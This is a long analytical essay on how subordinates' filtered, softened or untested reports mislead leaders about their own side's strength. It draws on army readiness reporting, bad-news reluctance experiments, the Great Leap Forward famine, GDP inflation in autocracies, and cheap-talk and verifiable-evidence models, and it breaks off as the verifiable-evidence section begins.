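# How filtered reports from subordinates distort leaders' judgements of their own capabilities

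## What does it mean for leaders to be misinformed about their own side?

Leaders of large organisations seldom see for themselves what those organisations can do. They rely on reports, whether about how many tanks work or how software performed in tests. The people who write these reports are usually responsible for the results, so a bad figure reflects badly on them. Filtered information means reports that lose or soften unwelcome content on the way to the leader. It is harmful because it misleads leaders about their side's capability, meaning what an army, product or system can actually do when someone uses it. The consequences are worst when leaders discover their mistake in war. Tyler Jost (2024), in the introduction to *Bureaucracies at War*, asks why states start wars that they go on to lose, and why their leaders so often expect to win.

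In an invented example, a general commands ten brigades. Her staff tells her that nine are ready to fight, but only five are. The four brigades wrongly counted as ready were each included for a different reason.

- **A lie.** The colonel knows that most of his vehicles would break down on the first day's march. He signs a form that rates the brigade ready.
- **An omission.** The colonel reports, truthfully, that he has full crews and a full set of vehicles. He leaves out that he has ammunition for two days.
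- **A softened summary.** The colonel sends up a candid page: ready, except that his engineers cannot bridge a river and his radios fail in the hills. A staff officer has one line per brigade and three colours to choose from, and he picks green.
- **A test nobody ran.** The vehicles have sat in a shed for a year. The colonel believes that they work, the staff believes him, and everyone passes on faithfully what he believes.

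Scholars of organisations have mostly studied the first three. Fulk and Mani, in *Distortion of Communication in Hierarchical Relationships*, use "distortion" to mean the modifying of messages on their way to a receiver, and nobody modified any message about the brigade in the shed. The general is just as wrong about that brigade, but the remedy is different. An investigator can catch a liar by comparing what he wrote with what he knew. Nobody knew the condition of the vehicles in the shed, so somebody has to drive them to find out.

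In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer draws similar distinctions for statesmen. A liar makes a statement that he knows or suspects to be false and hopes others will believe it. Someone who spins stresses the convenient facts and plays down the rest, and someone who conceals keeps quiet. Mearsheimer's definition of a lie is broader than the everyday one because it includes arranging true facts to lead the listener to a false conclusion. By that definition, the colonel with two days' ammunition may well be a liar, depending on why he chose those facts, but the general is equally misled either way. Mearsheimer sets honest error aside because his subject is truthfulness rather than truth, but a general deciding whether to fight has to consider it too.

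Mearsheimer also thinks that listeners can protect themselves fairly well against spin and concealment. They can weigh the speaker's motives, ask for more information, or listen to rivals who spin the other way, and foreign policy has many such rivals. This is plausible for a public with newspapers, but less so for a general who hears about each brigade from one colonel. The general also may not know which question to ask, a problem Mearsheimer concedes for listeners in general.

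This also happens in real armies. For *Lying to Ourselves*, a study from the US Army War College, Wong and Gerras (2015) talked with scores of American officers about the reports they send to their superiors. One captain had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were in working order, though he believed all of them would break down if they had to move. Some officers in Iraq and Afghanistan did not report contacts with the enemy, because every contact required a slide presentation that they thought useless. A captain described property counts in which a piece of plastic with the right serial number might be counted as an antenna, and added, "We weren't lying." A senior officer said that people skip the inspection every new company command should have within 90 days and make up the result. One brigade commander had to submit a situation report each Friday, so the battalions wrote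 theirs on Thursday and the companies wrote theirs on Wednesday, describing events that had not happened yet.

These are anecdotes, and Wong and Gerras did not measure how common any of it is. Many officers at first denied ever filing a false report, and the admissions tended to come after about twenty minutes and some pressing for specifics. The officers may have needed that time to be candid, or the questions may have become leading. The stories are good evidence that a professional army produces all these kinds of bad report, but we can't infer much from them about how far its readiness figures are off.

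### Wishful thinking and deliberate deception

Two other things can leave a leader making false claims about her own strength, and writers often run them together with filtered information.

A general's staff may correctly tell her that five brigades are ready, and she may still persuade herself that the other five will manage once the shooting starts. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, stresses that leaders can miscalculate even when reports are accurate and the bureaucracy works well. She cites Robert Jervis's observation that decision-makers tend to fit what they learn into theories they already hold. But Brooks (2008), in *Shaping Strategy*, a study of how political and military leaders assess strategy together, argues that psychological accounts often assume leaders had the information and misread it. Often they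 never had it, and then even the most lucid leader has trouble judging her options.

If the general knows the figure is five and tells the enemy nine, she is lying. Nikita Khrushchev did something like this when he exaggerated the size of the Soviet missile force, an example that the bookseller Powell's gives in its description of Mearsheimer's *Why Leaders Lie*. If she says nine because her staff told her nine, she is wrong but truthful in Mearsheimer's sense, and the enemy hears the same boast. Mearsheimer argues that leaders lie to other countries much less often than one might think. If he is right, a false boast is weaker evidence of a lie than it seems.

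These categories are harder to separate in practice. Several officers in Wong and Gerras's study had rated the readiness of allied local forces. The ratings dropped when a new American unit arrived and rose again as that unit prepared to go home. A colonel who described the pattern said of the regular reviews with the commanding general, "Everyone wanted to believe what they wanted to believe." The raters' filtering made it easier for their superiors to believe what they wanted, and the superiors' wishful thinking made it easier for the raters to filter.

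A historian needs three figures to tell the explanations apart: the one in the brigades' own records, the one the general received, and the one the general used when she had no reason to pretend.

| Explanation | In the brigades' records | Reached the general | Used by the general in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, omission or softened summary | five | nine | nine |
| Test nobody ran | no test result | nine | nine |
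| Wishful reading | five | five | nine |
| Deliberate deception of others | five | five | five |

The first figure comes from test records and maintenance logs, the second from archives of briefings, and the third from minutes, diaries, recordings or later interviews. Records from before the war are the most reliable, since the people who wrote them did not know how it would end. Interviews are less reliable because a beaten leader has good reason to say that his subordinates deceived him, and they may be just as inclined to remember warning him. Sometimes a pattern in the reports is enough to show that they are inaccurate. If a unit's rating changes with the schedule of the officer who gives it, rather than with anything that happened to the unit, it cannot be measuring the unit very well.

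The first column of the table is harder to fill in than it looks. Jost uses case studies based on archives and interviews to argue that leaders could have avoided miscalculation by using information their officials already had. Mastro objects that this treats the information as clear and factual, when much of it was incomplete and agencies interpreted it differently. The outcome of a war does not settle the question either because, as Brooks points out, states with sound assessment sometimes lose and states that make tremendous mistakes sometimes get lucky.

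### What a report is worth

Economists call the general the principal, the person who decides, and each colonel an agent, who acts or reports on her behalf. In a long chain of command, most people are principals to those below them and agents to those above. A report of readiness is a signal, meaning evidence that is correlated with the truth but can be wrong. How much it should change the general's mind depends partly on her prior belief, which is what she thought before the report arrived. Bayes' rule combines the report with that belief by comparing how likely the report would be if the unit were ready with how likely it would be if the unit were not.

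Suppose the army is either strong, with nine brigades ready, or weak, with five, and the general starts out 60 per cent confident that it is strong. Of a hundred generals in her position, sixty would command strong armies and forty weak ones.

If staffs are honest, all sixty strong armies report "nine", and perhaps four of the forty weak ones also do so by mistake. Sixty of the sixty-four generals who read "nine" therefore have strong armies, so a general who reads it should raise her confidence that her army is strong from 60 per cent to about 94.

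Suppose sixty of a hundred generals have strong armies, and every general's staff reports "nine" whatever the army's strength. A general who reads "nine" learns nothing from it, because all hundred generals receive the same report. Her confidence that her army is strong should stay at 60 per cent.

Most real staffs fall somewhere between. Write *p* for the prior belief that the army is strong and *q* for the chance that a weak army sends up good news, and assume that strong armies always send it. Then after a good report the belief should be

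*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *q* is 0.8, thirty-two of the forty weak armies report "nine", so a general who hears "nine" should raise the estimated chance that the army is strong from 60 per cent to 65 (sixty out of ninety-two). The other eight weak armies report "five", which is conclusive because no strong army in this example sends that report. Where good news is routine, a report of weakness is far more informative than a favourable one.

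The formula also separates being uninformed from being misinformed. A general who knows that her staff always sends good news is uninformed. Her confidence stays at 60 per cent, and she knows how little she knows. A general who thinks the same staff is honest is misinformed, because she is wrong about her staff's *q*, and her confidence rises to 94 per cent on reports that carry no information. But *q* can be high even when nobody is dishonest. A colonel whose vehicles have sat in the shed for a year would sincerely report them ready whether they run or not, so his report is as uninformative as a liar's.

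Such an arrangement can last, even though it tells the general nothing, because it is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own, given what the others do. Suppose every colonel reports "ready" and the general, knowing this, ignores the reports. She gains nothing by starting to believe them. A colonel who alone admits that his brigade is not ready gains nothing either, because he draws blame that the others escape. All of them might prefer an honest system, but none can bring it about alone. The general could do better if she could work out *q*, but that is hard when a colonel can easily report "ready" whatever the state of his brigade and can withhold an unfavourable test record.

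### Why one's own strength is a special case

An enemy hides its weaknesses, so a general who misjudges them has usually lacked access to the evidence. But the evidence of her own army's weaknesses is in her own depots, and somebody on her side has seen the broken vehicles or could go and look at them the same day.

Theories of war have tended to assume that leaders know their own side well. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) considers three reasons why two states might disagree about who would win. Emotion might bias their leaders, analysts might reach different conclusions because war is so complicated, or one state's leaders might have private information, for instance about their own military capabilities. Fearon argues that only private information is a fully rational explanation. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with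 the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. The same reasoning applies inside a single army. If a colonel thinks that his brigade cannot fight and the general thinks that it can, and both are reasoning well, then the colonel knows something that the general does not. In Fearon's account, the state's leaders hold the private information, but when subordinates filter their reports, some of it never reaches those leaders.

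Brooks explains why leaders cannot easily bypass their officers. Officers know more about the forces than politicians do, through training and daily contact with the organisation, and a political leader also has an economy and a foreign policy to run. Even a leader well versed in military matters has to rely on the people who run the armed forces. Those people have a stake in what they report, because a colonel who assesses his own tanks is also assessing his own work. An intelligence analyst is not responsible for the condition of the enemy's tanks, though he may overstate their number because a frightening enemy justifies a larger budget.

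In 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was misinformed about both the enemy and his own army. According to Brooks, the crisis began when he received a report that Israel was sending forces to its border with Syria. He soon learned that the report was false but escalated anyway, asking the United Nations to withdraw its troops from the Sinai and then closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping on 22 May. Israel attacked Egypt's airfields on 5 June, and Egypt's part in the war ended in devastating defeat a day and a half later. Nasser admitted that he had gone to war with a poor assessment of how badly his forces would do. Unlike the false report about Israel, this error became clear to him only through defeat. His admission alone would be weak evidence, as any defeated leader's would be, but Brooks also cites historical accounts of politicised intelligence and of Nasser competing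 with his military chief for control of military policy. She expects officers to guard what they know in such a setting.

Nobody could have told him everything. An estimate of military strength has to include training and leadership as well as equipment, and a maintenance log doesn't measure training or leadership. How an army will fight also depends on its enemy. So even in principle, only some of the facts about a leader's own side are available, and mostly to people other than the leader.

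Why do subordinates, even well-meaning ones, report better news than they have, and why can't a leader who suspects this simply discount the reports? Why would a ruler choose advisers who inform him badly? Jost's answer is that the institutions that give a leader the best information also give officials the power to punish him. How does overestimating one's own army lead to bluffing and war? Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Russia in its invasion of Ukraine are the familiar cases, and they also raise the questions of who exactly was deceived and whether dictators are in fact worse informed than elected leaders. Companies and public agencies misjudge their own products too, and AI developers, who also learn what they have built largely through reports from subordinates, may be prone to the same error. If they are, it matters a great deal which of the many proposed remedies have evidence behind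 them.

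## Why do subordinates report better news than they have?

Some rulers prefer to appoint flatterers and cowards, but fairly honest people in ordinary organisations also have reasons to report better news than they have. A general who replaced all her colonels would probably be reading the same good news a year later, because the new colonels would answer to the same superior, compete for the same promotions, and find it just as unpleasant to tell her that a brigade cannot fight.

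### Pay that depends on the boss's opinion

Often nobody can measure a subordinate's work, so his superior rates it by her own impression. Prendergast's mathematical model in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how such ratings push workers to repeat what their supervisors already think. In the model, a worker studies a question for his employer. He finds better evidence if he works harder, but the employer cannot see how hard he worked, and the true answer emerges too late to settle his pay. The employer does know the supervisor's view. If the worker and the supervisor have both looked at the same thing, their views should tend to agree, so the employer rewards the worker when they do. A worker who has some idea of what the supervisor thinks therefore has a reason to shift his report toward it.

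Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A general wants to know whether a new radio works in the hills, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. She has formed an impression from a short demonstration, and such impressions are right 70 per cent of the time. She sends a staff officer to test the radio for a week. If he does the tests properly, his finding will be right 80 per cent of the time. If he skips them, he can only guess. She promises him a bonus if his finding matches her impression, but doesn't tell him what that impression is.

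An officer who tests the radio and reports honestly will match her in 62 cases out of a hundred. They are both right in 56 of those (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) and both wrong in 6 (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). An officer who guesses will match her in 50. The bonus therefore gives him a reason to do the tests, and also to report what he finds, because his finding is his best guide to what she thinks. The arrangement helps her too, because when they agree they are right in 56 cases out of 62, so his agreement should raise her confidence from 70 per cent to about 90.

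Now suppose she mentions her opinion over dinner, after the tests but before he files his report. He can match her every time by writing down what she said. If he reports his own evidence instead, he will contradict her in 38 cases out of 100 and lose the bonus each time. He would be right in 24 of those cases and she in 14. So if he copies her opinion, most of the findings he drops would have corrected her. She learns no more from his agreement than from a staff that always reports "nine".

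In this example, the general wants the truth and the officer has no particular wish to please her. He conforms because of a payment she introduced to make him work. In *Dysmemic Pressure*, a preprint on why organisations deceive themselves, McEntire (2024) also concludes from Prendergast that yes men result from how bosses evaluate people rather than from a defect of character. McEntire adds that when a subordinate contradicts his boss, she may doubt his competence or scrutinise his reasoning.

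A larger bonus makes the officer work harder but also lie more readily. Suppose he would need £60 to make up for a week in the hills testing the radio. Testing raises his chance of the bonus by 12 percentage points, so he will go only if the bonus is at least £500. But if he then learns that the general disagrees with him, an honest report will cost him the whole £500. An officer who would give up at most £200 to avoid signing a false report would therefore lie. He would have stayed honest for a bonus of £100, but that would have been too small to make him test the radio. If he expects to hear the general's opinion before he reports, this kind of bonus gives him no reason to test it at all.

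Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also expects firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more, which makes sense if subordinates mostly repeat what their leaders already think. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) examine supervisors who reward their favourites. The remedies include weakening the link between performance and pay, attaching wages to jobs, and allocating rewards by bureaucratic rules. Prendergast and Topel argue that having somebody check supervisors' decisions directly also creates yes men. Armies already pay by rank, which should help, though promotion usually depends on a superior's written opinion.

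The model predicts that subordinates will agree with the boss, which does not always produce good news. If everybody knows that the general thinks the radio is useless, the officer will report that it is useless. Conformity produces optimism only when subordinates think the boss is optimistic, as she is likely to be about a radio she ordered or a plan she approved. This may explain why the ratings of allied forces in Wong and Gerras's study fell at the start of each American unit's tour and rose by the end. A new unit may expect to find problems, and a departing unit would like to see progress. A simple preference for good news would explain the rise but not the fall. Prendergast's paper is theoretical, however, and does not show how much of the good news in a real army comes from conformity.

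### Reluctance to carry bad news

People also hold back bad news when they have nothing to gain by it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages", and in 1970 published an experiment that tested it. According to The Decision Lab's summary of the research, *The MUM Effect*, the participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once because there was very good news for him or, in the other version, very bad news. Lester, who was the experimenters' accomplice, then walked in.

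*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of 36 participants told a man he had a phone message. When the news was good, 82 per cent also told him it was good. When it was bad, only 26 per cent told him it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The participants had not caused the news, hardly knew him, and stood to lose nothing obvious by telling him. Most of those with bad news told him truthfully about the message but left out that the news was bad, much as a colonel might report that his crews are at full strength but not that he has only two days' ammunition.

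In a 1972 follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and a colleague, each participant sat in a waiting room with two accomplices, one of whom was expecting news. The news arrived after both accomplices had left, and then one of them came back. When the one expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other accomplice returned, 85 per cent of participants explained what had happened, whether the news was good or bad. People seem reluctant to give bad news to the person it affects, but fairly willing to tell anybody else. A colonel might therefore complain freely about his vehicles to another colonel but say nothing about them to the general.

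Later researchers mostly found the effect again. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) reports an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders were more likely to post cards with good news than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) reports an experiment in which 165 women each gave another woman good or bad news. The women took longer to give bad news, whether to a close friend or a stranger.

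People may share good news sooner than bad because they are eager to share the good, reluctant to share the bad, or both. To test this, Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had participants give strangers a high, middling or low test score. Participants delayed longer with middling scores than with high ones, and longest with low ones, so both explanations seem to hold. A leader who punished nobody for bad news might therefore still hear good news first.

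Researchers disagree about whether people hesitate to give bad news because they dislike causing distress or because they worry about how they will look. The Decision Lab describes an experiment in which Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked people to give somebody a test result. Those who thought the test-taker could see them were much slower to give bad results than good ones. Those who thought they were out of sight gave both equally quickly, which suggests that the hesitation was partly a show of concern.

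Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found nearly the opposite. Students imagined that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend then asked about it. On a seven-point scale, their reluctance to tell the friend averaged 5.44 if the friend had failed and 2.27 if she had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted this reluctance strongly, fear of blame only weakly, and fear of seeming insensitive not at all. But the students only imagined the scene, and it involved a close friend who was responsible for her own failure. Bond and Anderson measured what people did, which is probably better evidence about behaviour at work.

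It's hard to say how far any of this carries over to a chain of command. The participants in the 1970 experiment were not responsible for the bad news. A colonel often is, which gives him more reason to keep quiet, but reporting is also part of his job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions down to their subordinates. They expected the students to avoid giving refusals in person by sending memos, but the students most often delivered bad news face to face. The students could not choose to say nothing, and the news was going down the hierarchy rather than up, so the study did not test what a colonel tells a general. It does suggest that a clear duty to deliver a message changes how people treat it.

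Some evidence comes from real workplaces. Dibble's dissertation mentions an agency for disabled people whose staff took longer to tell applicants that they would be refused help than that they would receive it. The Decision Lab describes Fulk and Mani's survey of more than 300 employees at a large public utility. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found the supervisor supportive said they distorted their reports less, while those who were unsure what their job required said they distorted them more. But people who distort reports may not admit it, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Honest dealings may also have led to the trust, rather than resulted from it.

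When a boss is pessimistic, an officer who wants his report to match her opinion will exaggerate the problems, while one who dislikes upsetting people will still play them down. When she is optimistic, both will play the problems down, and it may be impossible to tell from their reports whether the cause is conformity or reluctance to upset her.

### Competing for promotion

A colonel who wants to become a general has to look better than the other colonels. If they exaggerate, an accurate report makes him look worse than he is, so he may have to exaggerate to keep his place. The best-known case is China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong launched in 1958 to rapidly industrialise the country and raise farm output.

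In 1957 China's Communist Party had persecuted many officials as "rightists", and the survivors had good reason to show enthusiasm. In 1958 local leaders announced enormous harvests from model fields, which they called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. A county that reported an ordinary harvest looked backward, and perhaps disloyal, beside a neighbour that claimed an enormous one. The exaggerations accumulated as reports passed up to Beijing. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, nearly double the 195 million of 1957. In August 1959 it cut the figure to 250 million, and its later statistics put the harvest at 200 million, which makes the first figure almost 90 per cent too high.

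These numbers mattered because the state set quotas for the grain it took from the countryside by how much it expected each place to produce. In 1959 it took more grain than in 1958, although food production had fallen by 13 per cent, according to a draft by Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*. The final version, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), puts the number of deaths in rural areas at between 16.5 and 45 million.

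Meng and colleagues do not think the country as a whole had too little food. On average, rural areas kept enough to avoid a severe famine, so the shortage must have been very uneven. They also found that only in the famine years did more people die in the regions that grew more food per person. They blame a procurement system that took a larger share of the expected harvest from productive regions and did not lower the quota when the harvest fell.

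An invented example shows how such a system can starve people in the more productive places. Each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year, and the state takes everything it expects a county to grow above 250 kilograms a head. The harvest then comes in 10 per cent below expectations. The last row adds a poor county whose leader has claimed too much.

| Kilograms of grain per person | Expected harvest | Quota | Actual harvest | Left to eat |
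|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich county | 600 | 350 | 540 | 190 |
| Poor county | 300 | 50 | 270 | 220 |
| Poor county that boasts | 400 | 150 | 270 | 120 |

If the rich county and the honest poor county have the same population, they keep an average of 205 kilograms of grain per person, which is enough. The rich county still goes hungry, because a tenth of a large harvest is a lot of grain and the quota does not shrink to match. Nobody lied in either county. The state relied on old information and had no quick way to get better information. The county that exaggerates its harvest fares worst, because its quota counts grain that never existed. False reports could therefore have made the famine much worse, but a famine with this pattern is not enough to prove that officials lied.

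If rigid quotas caused most of the deaths, deaths should be highest where harvests had been good before, whereas if boasting was the main cause, they should be highest where officials had the most to gain by it. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) looked for the second pattern in the careers of provincial leaders.

*Displays of Loyalty* (Farley, 2011), a blog post on the research, describes officials' prospects for promotion. The Politburo, the party's top body, had about twenty members, most of whom had fought as guerrillas before 1949, and an official without that record had little hope of joining. Full members of the party's Central Committee ranked next, followed by alternate members. A full member had almost no chance of further promotion, but an alternate could still gain full membership and its much greater privileges.

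In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen reported that provinces under alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 per cent higher than provinces under full members. They linked this to an increase of about 1.11 deaths per thousand people in the excess death rate. Writers still cite these results as proof that ambition worsened the famine. But in 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which published the article, issued an expression of concern. They warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, including misreported models and miscalculated indicators. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can simply rerun the analysis.

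*The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014), by one of the same two authors, had by then tried a different method. It compared officials who only just ranked as full members with those who only just missed it, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike. The gap in grain procurement between these officials was three times the average gap between all alternate and all full members. This is a better design, but the finding would be more reassuring from a researcher with no stake in the original claim. The study also measures how much grain officials took, and an official could strip a province of its grain to impress Mao without lying about the harvest. So there is decent reason to think that ambition mattered, but rather little quantitative evidence that it worked through false reports.

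### Did Mao know?

Some historians doubt that Mao's subordinates deceived him much. In April 1959 he wrote to local officials urging them to report their real yields, so he already knew that many reports were inflated. That July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent him a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward and its exaggerated output figures. Mao had the party leadership condemn Peng, replaced him as minister, and began a campaign against officials with similar doubts.

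If officials deceived Mao, we would expect him to have used the inflated figures in private and changed course soon after he learned the truth. If he knew the truth and did not want to hear it, his private remarks should show doubt while the state kept taking grain. The April letter and the heavy procurement of 1959 fit the second account better. But the corrected figure of August 1959 was still a quarter too high, so Mao could have stopped believing the wildest claims and still thought the countryside had grain to spare.

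Both accounts are probably partly right, and one can follow the other. Officials inflated their reports in 1958, and Mao found out about some of it, then punished Peng for saying so. Anyone who saw Peng fall had more reason to filter reports in 1960 than in 1958. Kung suggests that Mao had encouraged the competition to begin with. Shortly before the Leap, he promoted some lower-ranked but radical members of the Central Committee, which may have been meant to show the others what he rewarded.

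### Growth figures and night lights

Governments continued to exaggerate output after Mao, and not only in China. Martinez (2021), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with the light that satellites record at night. Richer places give off more light, and a statistics office cannot easily fake it. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so one whose economy grew by 3 per cent would report about 4 per cent.

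An autocracy might have more real growth for the same increase in night-time light, for example because its industries or electricity network are different. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), tested explanations of this sort, including urbanisation and the quality of the statistics office, and they did not account for the gap. The gap also widened when a government had more to gain by exaggerating, as in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country lost its eligibility for foreign aid. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that the inflated figures are concentrated in public investment and government consumption. They are largely absent from foreign trade, which the other country also records. An unusual economy is unlikely to produce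 all of these patterns, so manipulation is the more likely explanation, although 35 per cent is an average and a poor guide to any one country.

It is much less clear whom the figures deceive. A province may inflate its output to impress the capital, and the ruler may then believe the national total. Or the ruler may know the real total and order the statistics office to publish a better one. The published figure would look the same in both cases. The exaggeration before elections and after a loss of aid suggests that governments want to mislead voters and donors, which they can do while keeping accurate figures for themselves.

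The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary of Martinez's work, recalls the Soviet census of 1937, whose findings displeased the government. The civil servants in charge lost their lives for it. Stalin's government received their count, but the next officials to run a census would have known that they could be killed for an unwelcome one. Li Keqiang, later China's prime minister, was running a province in 2007 when, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he smiled and called GDP figures "for reference only". He looked at electricity use instead, so his province's published growth rate did not reflect what he believed.

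## Why can a leader not simply discount optimistic reports?

A general who knows that her staff exaggerates could try to correct for it. If the staff always reports two more brigades than are ready, she can plan on seven when they report nine. The economist Anthony Downs thought that superiors make such corrections all the time. In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he argued that senior officers distrust their subordinates' reports because they slanted their own when they were junior.

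Subtracting the exaggeration works if it is constant and the general knows its size. If subordinates always add two brigades, a report of nine ready brigades can only mean seven. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a more general model by Navin Kartik and colleagues, in which lying carries a penalty for the speaker or some listeners are gullible. Speakers in this model inflate their claims, but their reports can still reveal the exact truth if the scale has no upper limit.

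The general has only ten brigades, so her staff cannot report more than ten as ready. If they add two to the true number where they can, they will report "ten" whether eight, nine or ten are ready, and if she subtracts two she will plan on eight in every case. A form with three colours is worse, because a colonel who raises his brigade from the middle colour to green makes it look the same as a brigade that deserves green.

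The exaggeration may also change once she starts to correct for it. Colonels who notice that she subtracts two from their figures can add four. If she subtracts two from everybody's figure, she also underrates the honest colonels and gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

A leader with enough experience of her colonels might correct for some of this distortion. But often the report omits the information she wants, and she can't recover it by discounting what the report does include.

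### Reports that contain only a rough grade

A readiness report is often cheap talk, meaning a message that the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, covers the simplest version, in which the speaker knows a single number between 0 and 1. For a readiness report, that number could be the share of a colonel's vehicles that work, with every share equally likely.

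The true share of working vehicles is *θ*, and the general plans on a share *a*. She loses (*a* − *θ*)², so she wants to plan on the truth, and large errors hurt her much more than small ones. The colonel loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so he wants her to plan on slightly more than the truth, by an amount *b*, his bias. If *b* is 0.1 and half his vehicles work, he wants her to plan on 60 per cent, perhaps because better brigades get better assignments. He does not want her to plan on 95 per cent, because she might then give him a mission that his brigade cannot carry out.

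The colonel can credibly report a rough grade, but not an exact figure. If the general believed exact figures, a colonel whose true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would report 0.7. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative arrangement has two grades, "poor" if fewer than 30 per cent of the vehicles work and "good" otherwise. The general plans on the average for each grade, which is 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good".

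A colonel at the boundary, 0.3, wants her to plan on 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no preference between the two grades. Colonels below the boundary prefer 0.15 and those above it prefer 0.65. This is an equilibrium because no colonel gains by giving the wrong grade.

The same condition has to hold at every boundary, and it limits the number of grades. If one grade runs from *s* to *t* and the next from *t* to *u*, a colonel at *t* must find the two averages equally good, so *t* + *b* must lie halfway between them:

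((*s* + *t*)/2 + (*t* + *u*)/2) / 2 = *t* + *b*, which simplifies to *u* − *t* = (*t* − *s*) + 4*b*.

Each grade is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. When *b* is 0.1, the difference is 0.4, so two grades fit, with widths of 0.3 and 0.7. Three do not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which together exceed the length of the scale. When *b* reaches 0.25, the second grade alone would fill the scale.

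| Colonel's bias (*b*) | Grades | Boundaries | General's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact figure | none | 0 |
| 0.05 | three | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | two | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | two | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | one | none | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of her average squared error.)

A colonel who wants his leader to be only 25 points too optimistic can tell her nothing useful. If all his vehicles have broken down and he says nothing useful, she plans on 0.5, the average for all colonels. If he admits the truth and she believes him, she plans on 0. He wants her to plan on *b*, the size of his bias, so he admits the truth only if *b* is closer to 0 than to 0.5, which means below 0.25, or 25 points. With a larger bias, even the colonel with the worst brigade would rather keep quiet.

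No one in this equilibrium lies, and the general's estimates are correct on average. With *b* at 0.1, she plans on 0.15 for 30 per cent of colonels and 0.65 for the other 70 per cent, which averages to the true figure of 0.5, so she has no exaggeration left to subtract. But a colonel who reports "good" may have anywhere from 31 to 99 per cent of his vehicles working, and she has to plan on 65 per cent regardless. Taking off another 10 points to be safe would increase her typical error. She also knows least about the brigades with good reports, because the top grade always covers the widest range.

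The colonel doesn't benefit from his bias either. The general is right on average, so he never gets the extra 10 points of optimism he wanted, and he suffers from her errors just as she does. Wolitzky points out that with these preferences, speaker and listener both prefer the more informative equilibrium. The colonel would be better off if he could bind himself to report exact figures, but once he has counted his vehicles he would want to inflate the number.

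All this applies to a general who understands her colonels perfectly. A general who takes "good" to mean that nearly everything works makes much larger errors. A correction would help her, but at best it would reduce her errors to the typical ones in the table.

An adviser may mislead a leader who knows his bias, even when the two agree about which option is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) gives an example in which the adviser's only bias is that he places no value on doing nothing. Suppose a staff officer has tested two new radios, and the general can buy one or keep the old model. Radio A is worth either 1 or 7 to the army, and Radio B either 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. The old radio is worth 5.2 to the general but nothing to the officer.

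If he always recommended the better new radio, he would recommend A only when it was worth 7, and she would buy it. He would recommend B only when A was worth 1. B would then be worth 5 on average, so she would keep the old radio. An officer who knows that A is worth 1 and B is worth 4 therefore has a reason to recommend A. In equilibrium he does so in a third of such cases. That raises the average value of a recommended B to 5.2, and she accepts a quarter of his recommendations of B.

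The leader knows exactly how the officer is distorting his advice. But the A radios he recommends are still worth about 6.1 on average, so she buys every one, including some that are worth 1. Che and colleagues find that even if she could commit in advance to a rule for handling his advice, the best rule would leave some of the distortion in place. He distorts his advice only because he wants her to buy something, not because he is guessing at her opinion, as the officer in Prendergast's model does.

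### What a missing test result means

A test record is verifiable evidence, which a colonel can withhold but cannot forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such evidence to separate 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Their reasoning suggests that withholding evidence should fail completely.

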